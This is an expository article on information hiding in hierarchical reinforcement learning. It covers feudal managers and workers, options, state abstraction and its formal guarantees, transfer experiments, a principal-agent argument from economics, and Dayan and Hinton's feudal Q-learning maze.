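# Information hiding in hierarchical agents: when a high-level controller can safely ignore low-level state

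## Managers, workers and what each is allowed to see

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent's decisions between levels that work on different scales. The upper level, the manager, sets a task. The lower level, the worker, carries it out through a series of smaller choices, and then the manager sets another. Both are pieces of software, often inside one machine, and "sees" here means only "receives as input".

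Since 1992, designers have often deliberately limited what managers and workers see. The manager gets a coarse summary of the world instead of the worker's detailed readings, and the worker gets its task without the purpose behind it. This is called information hiding. In their survey of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary programming works the same way, since someone who calls a library function needs to know what it does but not how. They add that abstractions in a program can also obscure important details. Designers therefore need to know which details a manager can do without, and what goes wrong when it lacks the others.

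### A robot that delivers parcels

For example, a robot might carry parcels around one floor of an office building. Its manager picks the next room, and its worker turns the wheels. The worker's readings include the robot's position to the centimetre, its heading, the speed of each wheel, the battery's charge and whether the door ahead is open. The manager sees only which room the robot is in and whether the parcel is aboard.

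Taken as a whole, the robot faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of a decision problem that unfolds over time. It consists of a set of states (full descriptions of the situation), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward (a number received after each action) and a discount factor. The robot's reward is 1 when the parcel reaches the right desk and 0 at every other step. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. In an example with γ = 0.99 from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that gets there in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The robot therefore does better by delivering sooner, even though the reward itself doesn't depend on speed.

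A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it follows the policy from that state. A Q-value is the expected discounted reward from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Many learning methods estimate Q-values because an agent that has the correct Q-values for the best policy can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

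The Markov assumption is that the present state is enough to predict what follows each action, without knowing the past. The worker's full readings come close to satisfying this, but a less detailed description may not. When an agent's inputs leave out part of the state, the problem is partially observable. Murphy gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees a door. Many places in the maze could produce the same image, and each may call for a different action. In principle, the agent can use everything it has observed to keep updating the probability of each possible state, and choose the best action given those probabilities. Murphy notes that the exact calculation takes far too much computation to be practical.

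### Longer actions, shorter descriptions

"Go to the kitchen" takes many turns of the wheels, so the manager's choices do not fit a model in which every action lasts one step. The usual remedy now is the option, an action that may last many steps, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999). An option has a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In one of their examples, opening a door, the option may start only where there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. The robot's option "go to the kitchen" may start anywhere in the post room and stops when the robot crosses the kitchen threshold or a time limit runs out.

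Designers often train an option's policy by giving the worker a subgoal (a condition to bring about, such as being in the kitchen) and an internal reward for achieving it. The agent generates this reward itself, and it is separate from the reward for delivering the parcel.

For a manager that picks option *o* in state *s*, the Q-value is

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma^{k}\, V(s') \,\right]$$

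Here *k* is the number of steps the option lasts, *r* is the discounted reward collected along the way, *s′* is the state in which the option stops, *V(s′)* is the value of continuing from there, and 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes. The formula uses nothing else about the option's execution, so the manager can ignore details such as which way the wheels turned at the third second, provided it learns how the trip ended, how long it took and what reward it earned. Suppose the route to the right desk takes 15 steps through the kitchen and 17 by the corridor. With γ = 0.99, the Q-values of those choices in the post room are 0.86 and 0.84, so the manager should choose the kitchen.

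Options by themselves hide no part of the state from the manager. In the scheme of Sutton and colleagues, the upper level chooses less often but still sees the full state whenever it chooses. Therefore, if the agent predicts the outcomes of its options correctly, a plan made of options achieves the value that the planner calculated for it. They warn that planning with a simplified state generally carries no such guarantee, even when the predictions are correct, so the risk comes more from simplifying the state than from using longer actions.

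That summary is formally called a state abstraction. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a function, φ, that maps each ground state (the full state of the world) to an abstract state in a smaller set. For the robot, φ discards everything except the room and the parcel, so thousands of positions, headings and battery levels become the one abstract state "post room, parcel aboard". Abel and colleagues also use an example in which each room is an abstract state, and every option can start anywhere in a room and ends as soon as the agent leaves it. They mention the extreme case too, where φ maps every ground state to the same abstract state and the manager cannot tell situations apart.

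A φ that discards far less can still omit information the manager needs. Suppose the door between the post room and the kitchen is shut on half of all days, and the robot's φ leaves it out. The state "post room, parcel aboard" then doesn't reliably predict the result of "go to the kitchen". The past also becomes informative, because a failed attempt a minute ago is good evidence that the door is shut. The manager's description of the world may therefore lack the Markov property even when the worker's has it.

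### The two feudal principles

The idea of hiding information between the levels of a learning agent goes back to 1992, when Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, set out a design modelled on a feudal fiefdom. Each manager has absolute power over the level directly below it and answers to the level directly above, through as many levels as the designer likes. Two principles hold the design together. (The learning algorithm built on them, and its test in a maze, are a separate matter.)

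Information hiding is the principle that managers need to know the state only "at the granularity of their own choices of tasks". The manager does not see the fine detail of the state or the choices the worker made in carrying out its task. Information is also hidden from the worker, which receives its own task but not the task its manager is trying to fulfil. For example, the robot's worker is given "go to the kitchen" but not the address on the parcel.

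Upward hiding can deprive the manager of a fact it needs to choose well, such as the shut door. Downward hiding can make the worker miss a shortcut. The robot, ordered to the kitchen, may roll past the parcel's recipient standing in the post room. Dayan and Hinton concede that a worker that knew the higher task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. They accept the loss because following that reasoning to its conclusion would require every worker to have a state space as large as the whole problem, which would defeat the purpose of the hierarchy.

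Dayan and Hinton make an exception to upward hiding: managers must know the conditions under which a task counts as done and some measure of what it actually cost on each occasion. These are close to the quantities in the Q-value formula above, namely the state in which the option stops and the reward and time spent on the way. Without a completion test, a robot's manager might order the next leg of a trip from a room the robot never reached. Without the cost, it could not tell a 15-step route from a 17-step one. A standard figure for each trip would not be enough, because if a thick new carpet in the kitchen slows the wheels, the manager needs the measured cost to know that it should switch to the corridor. Short statements of the principle tend to omit this exception. Klissarov and colleagues, for instance, accurately describe feudal managers as relying on an abstracted state without the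 details the workers handle, but they leave out what the manager has to get back.

Under the other principle, reward hiding, the manager must reward the worker for completing its task whether or not this serves the higher-level goal. If the manager sends the robot to the kitchen by mistake, the worker is still rewarded for getting there. If the worker misses the kitchen and ends up in the right office instead, it gets no reward, even though the parcel is now where it belongs. Most of the manager's orders are bad early in learning, and this rule lets the worker learn to drive well while following them.

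Murphy describes reward hiding as the rule that only the top manager sees the reward from the environment. Not every system with "feudal" in its name follows this rule. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) takes what it calls a softer approach, in which the worker maximises *R + αRᴵ*, where *R* is the environment's reward, *Rᴵ* is an internal reward for following the manager's goals, and *α* is a weight set by the designer. Information hiding and reward hiding are independent. A designer could show the robot's worker the address on the parcel and still reward it only for reaching the kitchen.

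### Three things that "safe" can mean

In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (1999), Dietterich objected that the feudal design had introduced state abstraction "in an unsafe way". He argued that it made the manager's problem only partially observable, so Dayan and Hinton could offer no formal results about whether their method would converge or how well it would perform. Readers who come to this literature from AI safety can easily misread "unsafe", which here has nothing to do with people getting hurt, because the word covers at least three questions. The same φ can do well on some of them and badly on others. An abstraction is defined here as benign if it does well on all three, meaning that its omissions do not make the task unsolvable, lose much reward, or conceal harm that a fully informed and well-intentioned manager would avoid.

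**Can the task still be solved?** Suppose the post room has two doors, exactly one of which is open on any given day, and the manager's summary leaves out both. Any fixed rule that maps "post room, parcel aboard" to a next room sends the robot to the same door every time. On half of all days that door is shut, so the time limit runs out, the manager receives the same summary and it repeats the order. A manager that remembered its last attempt, or picked a door at random, would eventually get the parcel out. Dayan and Hinton named this kind of failure as their more serious concern.

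A poor set of tasks can have the same effect even when none of the state is hidden. Sutton and colleagues simulated a small world of four rooms in which every option led to a doorway, then put the goal in the middle of a room. Planning with those options alone could never completely solve the problem. Moves sometimes went in the wrong direction, so an agent with only the doorway options could reach the goal by chance on its way between doorways.

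In the earlier example, the single kitchen door is open on half of all days and the corridor is always clear. A manager that sees the door takes the kitchen when it can and the corridor otherwise, for an average value of about 0.85. A manager that does not see the door does best by always taking the corridor, for 0.84, a loss of about 0.01. Always ordering the kitchen would be much worse, about 0.43, because on half of all days the parcel would never arrive. So a φ can break the Markov property and still reduce the reward very little, provided that the manager has a good policy within its limits.

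Both of these questions have theorems. Some of the results require that nothing be lost. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) describes Andre and Russell's "safe state abstraction" as ignoring irrelevant parts of the state while maintaining optimality. Dietterich gives five conditions under which a learning method that ignores parts of the state still converges, though only to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best available given how the subtasks below it behave. Such a policy can be worse than the best policy for the whole task. Abel and colleagues tolerate a small loss and prove when a near-optimal policy can still be expressed in terms of the abstract states and the options. This is weaker than proving that an agent will find such a policy. For a reward like the robot's, which comes only from finishing the job, a tight enough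 bound on lost reward also settles solvability.

Diogo Carvalho, Francisco Melo and Pedro Santos have proved that Q-learning, a standard method for estimating Q-values, converges to the correct solution at every level of a feudal hierarchy too. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) summarises the result. Their proof had to account for the worker improving while the manager learns, which means the same order has different results over time. This is a different problem from that of a manager whose inputs leave out the door.

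An abstraction can preserve all the reward-relevant information and still hide harm from the manager. Suppose the worker discovers that the fastest route down the corridor runs close to the wall, where people stand and talk, and that the robot hits someone's ankle on every third trip. The reward is 1 for a delivery, regardless of collisions, and the manager's summary omits them too. The manager's Q-value for the corridor is still 0.84, which is exactly right for that reward. Theorems about lost reward can all hold while people get hurt, because they take the reward as given and don't cover harms it omits.

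If the designer subtracts half a point from *r* for each collision, the Q-value of the corridor falls, and the manager has a reason to send the robot another way, even though its summary of the state still contains no people. The harm now counts as lost reward, which the theorems cover. But under strict reward hiding, the worker still earns its full reward for reaching the far end of the corridor. If the manager has to use the corridor, the robot will keep running into people there until someone adds a collision penalty to the worker's reward as well.

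## Reasons to withhold information from a level of the hierarchy

For an ideal decision-maker acting alone, free information never hurts. The statistician David Blackwell proved a version of this in the early 1950s, and I. J. Good proved another in 1967. Let *a* be an action, *u(a)* the value it turns out to have, and *x* something the decision-maker could look at before choosing, such as whether the kitchen door is open. Then

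$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a\, \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid x]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a\, \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

The left side is the average result when an agent sees *x* before choosing the best action, and the right side is the result when it chooses without seeing *x*. The inequality holds because an agent that sees *x* can still ignore it and take the action it would have chosen otherwise. The parcel robot's manager earned 0.85 on average when it saw the door and 0.84 when it didn't.

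A designer therefore has reason to withhold information from a manager only when one of the assumptions behind this result fails. The result assumes that the decision-maker already knows the correct probabilities, can work out the best action for every *x*, and faces nobody who would act differently on learning that it had observed *x*. A learning robot, however, has to estimate its Q-values from a limited number of trips, in a building that may change after training. And if the lower level can anticipate the upper level's actions, the upper level's knowledge can change how the lower level behaves.

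### Fewer values to learn

Suppose the office floor has 20 rooms, and the robot's manager sees only which room it is in and whether the parcel is aboard. That makes 40 abstract states, and if the manager can order a trip to any of the 20 rooms, it has 800 Q-values to learn. If the manager also sees ten yes/no details that make no difference to the right choice, such as whether the lights are on or a wheel is warm, each one doubles the number of states. Together they multiply it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves the manager with 819,200 Q-values to learn. At 100 trips a day, the time needed to try every combination of state and trip once rises from eight days to more than 22 years.

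The same arithmetic supports downward hiding as well as upward hiding. If the worker saw which of 50 desks the parcel was for, it would have to learn to drive to the kitchen separately for each desk. Dietterich measured savings of this kind in a simulated taxi.

Hierarchies also save experience by using longer actions, and it is easy to credit hiding with savings that come from there. Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give formulas that separate the two. For an agent without a hierarchy, the amount of experience *N* needed to get within a fixed distance of the best policy grows as

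$$N \propto \frac{|S|\,|G|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

where |*S*|, |*G*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states, goals and actions. With a manager and a worker it grows as

$$N \propto \frac{|C_h|\,|\Omega|}{(1-\gamma^k)^3} + |C_l|\,|A|\,k^3$$

Here |Ω| is the number of options, *k* is the number of steps each option lasts, |*C_h*| is the number of state-goal pairs the manager can tell apart, and |*C_l*| is the number of state-option pairs the worker can tell apart. If nothing is hidden, |*C_h*| is |*S*| × |*G*| and |*C_l*| is |*S*| × |Ω|.

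For example, a walking robot might have 100 possible places, 1,000 possible body positions, 100 goals, 10 actions and 10 options of 10 steps each, with γ = 0.99. Without a hierarchy, the formula gives 10¹⁴. With a hierarchy in which both levels see everything, it gives about 1.2 × 10¹¹, so longer actions alone cut the figure by a factor of about 800. If the manager ignores body positions and the worker ignores places and goals, the figure drops to about 2 × 10⁸, a further factor of nearly 600. The formulas leave out constants, so only the rough ratios are meaningful. They also assume that the ignored variables are irrelevant to the level that ignores them.

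Both calculations treat every combination as a separate case to learn. A neural network can instead apply what it learned in one state to similar states, and with enough data it can learn that the lights don't matter. Withholding the lights from the manager removes the need to learn this.

### Parts that work in a new setting

*Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines* (Merel, Botvinick and Wayne, 2019), a review of research on animals and robots, lists "information factorization", or sending different information to different parts of the system, among the core principles of hierarchical control. According to the review, this reduces the experience needed for learning and lets designers reuse a part in a new setting, because a part that never receives a detail behaves the same way when that detail changes.

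In the main example from Merel and colleagues, a low-level walking controller receives joint angles and a simple steering signal but no camera image, so it can't come to depend on the look of the room where it learned to walk. Information can also be withheld from the high level. Because many different movements achieve the same goal, a high-level controller with little access to the state of the body can issue an abstract goal and leave the details to the level below. Merel and colleagues drew these principles partly from published work and partly from what they call craft-level insights among researchers, so the list is better read as a summary of experience than as a test.

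A rule can't respond to an input it doesn't have, so its behaviour stays the same when only that input changes. But this helps with reuse only if the right behaviour doesn't depend on the hidden detail. If the building's owner lays slippery tiles, a worker that doesn't sense the floor will drive as before and slide into the wall.

*Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (Christen, Jendele et al., 2020) introduces HiDe, a system that withholds information from both levels of its hierarchy. The manager receives the agent's position, the goal and a map of blocked spots, but nothing about the agent's joints. It computes a value for each spot on the map, starting from the goal and spreading outward through the free spaces. It also learns an estimate of how far the agent can get from its current position, which it uses to discount spots that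 are out of reach. The spot with the highest remaining value becomes the worker's subgoal, expressed as a direction and distance from the agent. The worker receives this subgoal and the positions and velocities of the agent's joints, but no map.

Even with this strict separation, the manager still learns some facts about the worker. If the worker fails to reach a subgoal within a set number of attempts, the manager's training data includes a penalty for choosing that subgoal. This resembles Dayan and Hinton's exception to information hiding, under which managers must learn whether a task was completed and at what cost.

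Christen and colleagues compared HiDe with three methods that give both levels the same state. Those three succeeded in 82% to 91% of attempts in the simple training maze, but never succeeded when it was reversed, flipped or rotated. A worker guided by a standard, non-learned path planner succeeded in only 25% of attempts in the training maze, but in 22% to 29% in the altered ones. HiDe generalised to new layouts without retraining and handled distances three times longer than those in training. The researchers also trained a manager with a simple rolling ball and then attached it to other bodies, including a humanoid with 17 joint movements and a robot arm that had to push a cube around obstacles.

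These results fit the argument for reuse, but they don't isolate hiding as the cause. HiDe's manager has a planner designed for maps, which the methods it was compared with lack. One of those methods had a top-down image of the maze and still scored 0 on the altered versions, so access to a map alone was not enough. Christen and colleagues attribute the results to the separation of inputs together with the map and the planner.

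### The ant and the box

A series of experiments with a simulated four-legged "ant" varied what the worker received while leaving the rest of the design alone. They use a method called KL-regularized learning, in which the agent has a default policy as well as its actual one. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big)\right]$$

where *r_t* is the reward at step *t*, π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the default policy and α sets how much the second term counts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If the agent turns left with probability 0.9 and the default policy does too, the penalty is 0. If the default policy is to turn left or right with equal probability, the penalty is about 0.37. The agent therefore pays for departing from its default behaviour and does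 so only where the reward makes it worthwhile.

The default policy learns alongside the agent by imitating it. If it received all the agent's inputs, it would become a copy of the agent, the penalty would vanish and the method would have no effect. So the designer withholds some inputs, usually the identity of the current task. The default policy then has to learn behaviour that is reasonable across many tasks, such as walking, and the penalty steers the agent towards that behaviour on new tasks.

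*Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) split both the agent's policy and the default policy into a manager and a worker. The agent's manager received all the available information. The worker never received the task, which is an example of downward hiding. It received only the manager's signals, information about the ant's own body and, in some versions, information about nearby objects. In most of the experiments, the agent and the default policy shared one worker.

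For one test they trained the ant on a mixture of two tasks. In half of the trials it had to walk to one of two targets, and in the other half it had to push a box to a target. They then moved the trained worker to a harder task, in which the ant had to push the box to one target and then walk to the other. The ant earned a reward of 10 for each part and a bonus of 50 for doing both. They compared a worker that had sensed only the ant's own body during training with one that had also received the position of the box.

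The transfer succeeded only when the worker had the box's position and the KL penalty stayed on during the new task. The other agents usually ended up walking to the target without moving the box properly. The manager observed the box the whole time, but that didn't make up for the worker's lack of information about the box's position. Pushing a box involves constant small corrections based on its position, and a worker trained without that information hadn't learned to make them.

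A design with no manager or worker, but with the same sort of default policy and inputs withheld, did about as well in this test. Tirumala and colleagues suggest that on tasks that take longer to learn, reusing a ready-made worker helps less, and being unable to change it is still a drawback. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which inputs to withhold than about the value of a hierarchy.

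A follow-up paper, *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020), studied learning the combined task from scratch. Most agents learned to walk to the target but then got stuck, because they never discovered that moving the box was rewarded. Agents did better with default policies that had some inputs withheld than with one that received everything, and they learned fastest when the default policy received the ant's proprioception and the box's position. The pattern was the same with and without a hierarchy.

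Tirumala and colleagues also ran the default policies by themselves to see what each had learned. With information about only its own body, the ant wandered about. When the policy also received the box's position, the ant went to the box and pushed it around. When it received the targets' positions instead of the box's, the ant walked towards the targets. They point out that the best choice of information depends on the later task. If that task penalized contact with the box, the policy given the targets' positions but not the box's might do better than the one that performed best here.

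A jumping task shows another limit to reuse. The ant first learned to walk to targets, then had to run down a corridor with a gap in the floor. The width of the gap varied from trial to trial. The ant could cross narrow gaps with its walking skills, but had to jump over wide ones. A worker frozen after the first task ended up performing worse than one that could keep learning.

The team also withheld details of the body from the manager. They trained a manager with the ant, which has eight motors, then gave it an untrained worker and a four-legged body with twelve motors. The new agent learned best when it kept the old manager and the KL term. In a simpler version on an 8 × 8 grid, the manager received only the coordinates of the agent and the goal. It learned with a body that moved one square per action, then was transferred to a body that needed eight actions in the same direction to move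 one square. The researchers could solve the eight-action version only through this transfer. The task gave a reward only when the agent reached the goal, but the KL term between the old manager and its default policy acted as a frequent reward that guided the new body towards the goal.

### How much to hide

Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical account of why hiding too much and hiding too little both do damage. They look at agents that learn skills on some tasks and then use them on others. Let *p* be the distribution of a network's inputs during the original training and *q* their distribution in the new tasks. If **b** is a set of inputs and **c** is a subset of it, then

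$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\mathbf{b})\,\|\,q(\mathbf{b})\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\mathbf{c})\,\|\,q(\mathbf{c})\big)$$

Removing inputs can never increase the difference between the data the network receives in training and the data it receives later, and often reduces it. An input that behaves the same way in the old and new tasks adds nothing to this difference, so by this measure leaving it in does no harm. Their other theorem gives a reason to keep inputs, because a default policy with more inputs can on average imitate the agent more closely and so preserve more of what the agent learned. They call this the trade-off between expressive and transferable skills.

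To test it, they varied how much history the manager's default policy received. This restricts the default policy but leaves the manager's own inputs unchanged, so it is neither upward nor downward hiding. In one environment, an agent practised going through pairs of corridors in a set order, then had to go through two or four in a new order. In the other, a robot arm practised stacking pairs of blocks with the lighter on top, then had to stack four by weight. The scores are averages over seven training runs.

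| What the default policy received | Two corridors (expert: 1) | Four corridors (expert: 8) | Four blocks (expert: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present observation only | 0.00 | 2.96 | 2.05 |
| Present and one step back | 0.80 | 6.33 | 3.13 |
| Ten steps back | 0.25 | 4.12 | 1.25 |
| Twenty steps back | 0.15 | 3.79 | 1.10 |
| Twenty steps back, with a learned filter | 0.92 | 7.03 | 3.36 |

Giving the default policy one step of history helped a great deal, but giving it ten or twenty steps undid most of the benefit. In the block task, a default policy with a long history did worse than one with no history. The differences were largest where rewards were rarest, as in the two-corridor task, where the agent received no reward until it finished.

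The last row is APES, a method from Salter and colleagues that learns what to hide. It multiplies each input by a weight between 0 and 1, and training penalises spreading the weight over many inputs, so an input keeps a large weight only if it is useful enough to offset the penalty. The trained filter relied mostly on the agent's recent actions, and in the block task it ignored parts of the observation entirely. Salter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems no longer strictly apply, because a weight close to zero doesn't fully remove an input. Still, APES beat every fixed choice in the table, and nobody had to guess the right amount of history.

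### Experience that neither level could use alone

In offline learning, an agent can't gather more experience and must learn from a fixed set of recordings made by some other policy. Cautious offline methods choose only among the actions recorded for the current situation, because estimates for untried actions can be far too high. If the only action recorded for a situation is a bad one, such a method has to choose it.

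Wibault and colleagues argue that a hierarchy can escape this if each level ignores what the other handles. Their example uses a body's pose and its location, and a concrete version goes like this. A walking robot is crouching by the door, and its goal is two metres to the south. The recordings contain three relevant moments:

- Crouching by the door, with that goal, the robot fidgeted on the spot.
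- Standing by the door, with the same goal, it set off two metres to the south.
- Crouching by the window, with a different goal that also lay two metres to the south, it took a good crouching step in that direction.

An agent without levels can make only small, aimless movements. For example, a robot can't reuse a movement it made by a door if its pose is now different, or one it made by a window if its location and goal have changed.

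When the decision is split between a manager and a worker, the manager ignores pose, so it treats crouching by the door and standing by the door as the same situation. The recordings for that situation include a good choice, which is to go two metres south. The worker ignores location and the final goal. It sees only a crouching body and an order to go two metres south, which matches what happened by the window, so it takes the crouching step. Each level chose only from its own recorded options, but the robot did something that nobody had recorded for that state and goal.

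Reusing experience in this way requires the manager to ignore pose and the worker to ignore location. Suppose the robot has crouched by the window but never by the door. If the manager took account of pose, it would find no good order for a robot crouching by the door, and if the worker took account of location, it would find no good step there. The orders must also apply in both places. "Go two metres south" does, but "go to the mat by the door" doesn't, so a worker given the second order couldn't use what it learned by the window. Location must also be irrelevant to the movement itself. If the floor by the door is wet, a step learned by the window may end in a fall.

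Withholding detail from a level can tighten the bound that Wibault and colleagues derive for the error of an offline agent. The bound depends on ρ, the largest ratio between how often the best policy would take some action in some situation and how often the recordings show it. If the best policy does something 1% of the time and the recordings show it 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 10. If the recordings never show it, the ratio is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error. When a level treats several situations as one, it pools their recordings, which can make an infinite ratio finite. The bound grows with the square root of ρ divided by the number of recorded steps, so lowering ρ by pooling tightens it in the same way as recording more steps.

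Q-Shaped Options learns its own set of orders by turning each stretch of recorded movement into an option. Training the worker's Q-values pushes the system to keep options separate if they call for different movements. It is also encouraged to merge options that are equivalent for the manager, because it trains the manager's Q-values too. Across 11 simulated tasks, including mazes, block-moving and puzzles, the system succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 49% for the best existing method.

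A more informative test of the argument compares learned options with a version that the team built for the purpose. Orders in that version specify the complete state to reach, so orders given in different places never match. It averaged 47%. On a giant maze with a humanoid body, learned options succeeded 90% of the time and complete target states 44%. Learned options did better on seven of the tasks, tied on one and did worse on three.

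Wibault and colleagues also tried each kind of training pressure alone. With only the worker's pressure, the system distinguished too many options, and success in a giant maze with an ant body fell from 68% to 38%, while success on a task with two cubes was unaffected. With only the manager's pressure, success in the maze stayed about the same, but success with the cubes fell from 70% to 47%. The team suspects that the options had lost details the worker needed for fine control.

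The system withholds the final goal from the worker, but both levels still receive the full state, including pose and location. In the ant maze, slowly changing parts of the state, such as location, accounted for 88% of the variation in the manager's state values, while fast-changing parts, such as the joints, accounted for 59% of the variation in the worker's policy. The levels therefore only partly ignore each other's variables, and the results support hiding information less directly than an experiment that withheld pose from the manager and location from the worker would. When outcomes depend on chance, the manager can also mistake a lucky result for a good order, because the system labels each stretch of movement with whatever happened to follow it. Wibault and colleagues note that the other methods that label past movement by its outcome share this problem.

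### Ignorance that makes a threat credible

All the reasons so far come from the difficulty of learning. Economics offers a reason for upward hiding that would apply even to a manager with unlimited data and computing power, because it comes from how the level below reacts. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) studies a principal, who sets the work, and an agent, who does it. It shows that when it becomes cheaper for the principal to learn about the agent's performance, the principal may find it harder to commit to threats. The agent then has less reason to work hard, and the principal can end up worse off.

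For example, suppose an employer hires someone for a project. Half of all candidates are able, and each candidate knows whether they are. If the employee is able and works hard, the project succeeds and is worth 10 to the employer. Otherwise it fails and is worth nothing. Working hard is worth −2 to the employee, and keeping the job afterwards is worth 5. Compared with hiring a replacement, keeping an able employee is worth 4 to the employer, and keeping one who isn't able is worth −6.

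Suppose the employer sees only whether the project succeeded, and threatens to dismiss anyone whose project fails. An able employee gets 5 − 2 = 3 by working and 0 by being idle, so they work. The threat is believable because a failed project now means that the employee isn't able, so the employer would want to dismiss them anyway. The employer gets (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 on average.

Now suppose the employer can also see, at no cost, whether the employee is able. If an able employee is idle and the project fails, the employer would still rather keep them, since that is worth 4. The employee can predict this, so they choose to be idle, which gets them 5, rather than work, which gets them 3. The employer gets half of 4, which is 2. The extra information lowers the employer's payoff by 5 because it removes their reason to carry out the threat.

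Ignorance stops helping if the employer can bind itself in another way, such as an enforceable rule that every failed project leads to dismissal. Under that rule, the informed employer also gets 7. Ignorance can also hurt the employer if success depends heavily on luck. Suppose hard work by an able employee succeeds only 30% of the time. The chance of keeping the job is then worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 an employee loses by working, so nobody works. The uninformed employer dismisses everyone and gets 0, while the informed one keeps the able employees and still gets 2. Finally, employees must believe that the employer is uninformed, because an employer who could secretly check after a failure would be in the same position as an informed one.

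A later working paper, *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009), showed that cutting the flow of information between the two parties can also strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows. Separately, ignorance may protect an overseer from manipulation by the agents below it, an argument with its own literature.

A designer who writes both levels of a robot's software can usually get commitment more easily without withholding information. Reward hiding, for example, is a fixed rule that the designer can enforce no matter how much the manager sees. Crémer's argument has more force when the manager decides on rewards or dismissals case by case and the worker can predict those decisions.

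## Feudal Q-learning and how a poor division of states makes a task unsolvable

Dayan and Hinton built the two feudal principles into an algorithm called feudal Q-learning and tested it in a maze of squares. The agent moves one square at a time and doesn't know at first where the goal is. The algorithm runs ordinary Q-learning at several scales at once, with a separate table of Q-values for each manager. In this version, a Q-value is the length of a path, so lower is better.

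### Orders at every scale

The designer divides the maze into quarters, then divides each quarter the same way, down to single squares. An 8 × 8 maze, such as the one in Dayan and Hinton's illustration, has 4 quarters, 16 blocks of four squares and 64 single squares. There is one manager for the whole maze, one for each quarter and one for each block. Only the managers whose areas contain the agent are active.

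An order is either to move north, south, east or west into the next area of the same size, or to search for the goal inside the current area. The search order, which Dayan and Hinton write as an asterisk, has no counterpart in ordinary Q-learning. It is the only order used at the scale of the whole maze, since there is no other area to move to. At the scale of a single square, every order is a move because the square contains no smaller areas to search.

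The agent chooses each step from the top down:

1. The manager of the whole maze looks up which quarter the agent is in and chooses an order, say "south".
2. The manager of that quarter receives "south" and looks up which block the agent is in. For each order it could give next, its table holds an estimate of the length of the path into the southern quarter. It might choose "east" to get around a barrier.
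3. The manager of that block receives "east", looks up which of the four squares the agent is on, and chooses a single move.

The lower manager chooses based on a state that includes the order from above. The quarter's manager has four blocks, five orders it might receive and five it might give, which makes 100 Q-values. Its state doesn't include which square of the block the agent is on or why the agent should go south. Managers favour the orders with the best Q-values but sometimes try others, which keeps the agent exploring.

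This doesn't reduce the total number of values to learn. In a 32 × 32 maze, ordinary Q-learning needs 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 Q-values. A feudal hierarchy that goes down to single squares needs about 29,000, most of them at the bottom, where 256 managers each have to learn to carry out five orders. The manager at the top has only 20 values to learn. The upper levels have little to learn, and the lower levels acquire skills they can use for any goal. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that the design can be very inefficient for a single task, because each manager has to learn to obey every order, including useless ones. They expect it to be more useful where tasks change.

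### Learning only from obedience

When a move takes the agent into a new area at some level, the manager at that level updates its Q-value only if the levels below obeyed their orders. Dayan and Hinton want managers to learn only from "the honest labour of sub-managers". Suppose a quarter's manager orders "east", but the block's manager is still untrained and takes the agent out of the south side. Without this rule, the quarter's manager would record the consequences of going south as the consequences of ordering "east".

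The system learns from the bottom up. Lower managers rarely obey at first, so upper managers learn almost nothing. Once the lower managers can navigate, the upper managers learn quickly because they have few states.

Control returns to a manager only when the agent enters a new area at that manager's level, so a manager that gave an impossible order, such as to search for the goal in a region that doesn't contain it, would never regain control. Dayan and Hinton therefore add a time-out. They don't specify how a time-out changes the Q-values, although the system did learn to avoid impossible orders.

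### What happened in the maze

Dayan and Hinton compared feudal Q-learning with ordinary Q-learning in a 32 × 32 maze, measuring the average number of steps to the goal from all the test positions after different amounts of training. The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders and on searching in the wrong places. Later it learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning. If the top manager predicts that the goal is in another quarter of the maze, it can send the agent there with one order, whereas an ordinary Q-learner has to find its way there square by square. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the feudal system overtook ordinary Q-learning sooner when the maze was more complex.

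They then moved the goal. The feudal system again started slowly, because it kept searching the old location, but again overtook the ordinary Q-learner. Its lower managers had already learned how to get around the maze, while the ordinary Q-learner had learned only how to reach one target.

Dayan and Hinton advise interpreting these results with care because they made little effort to tune the learning settings. The feudal system also combines longer actions, reusable skills and hidden information, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

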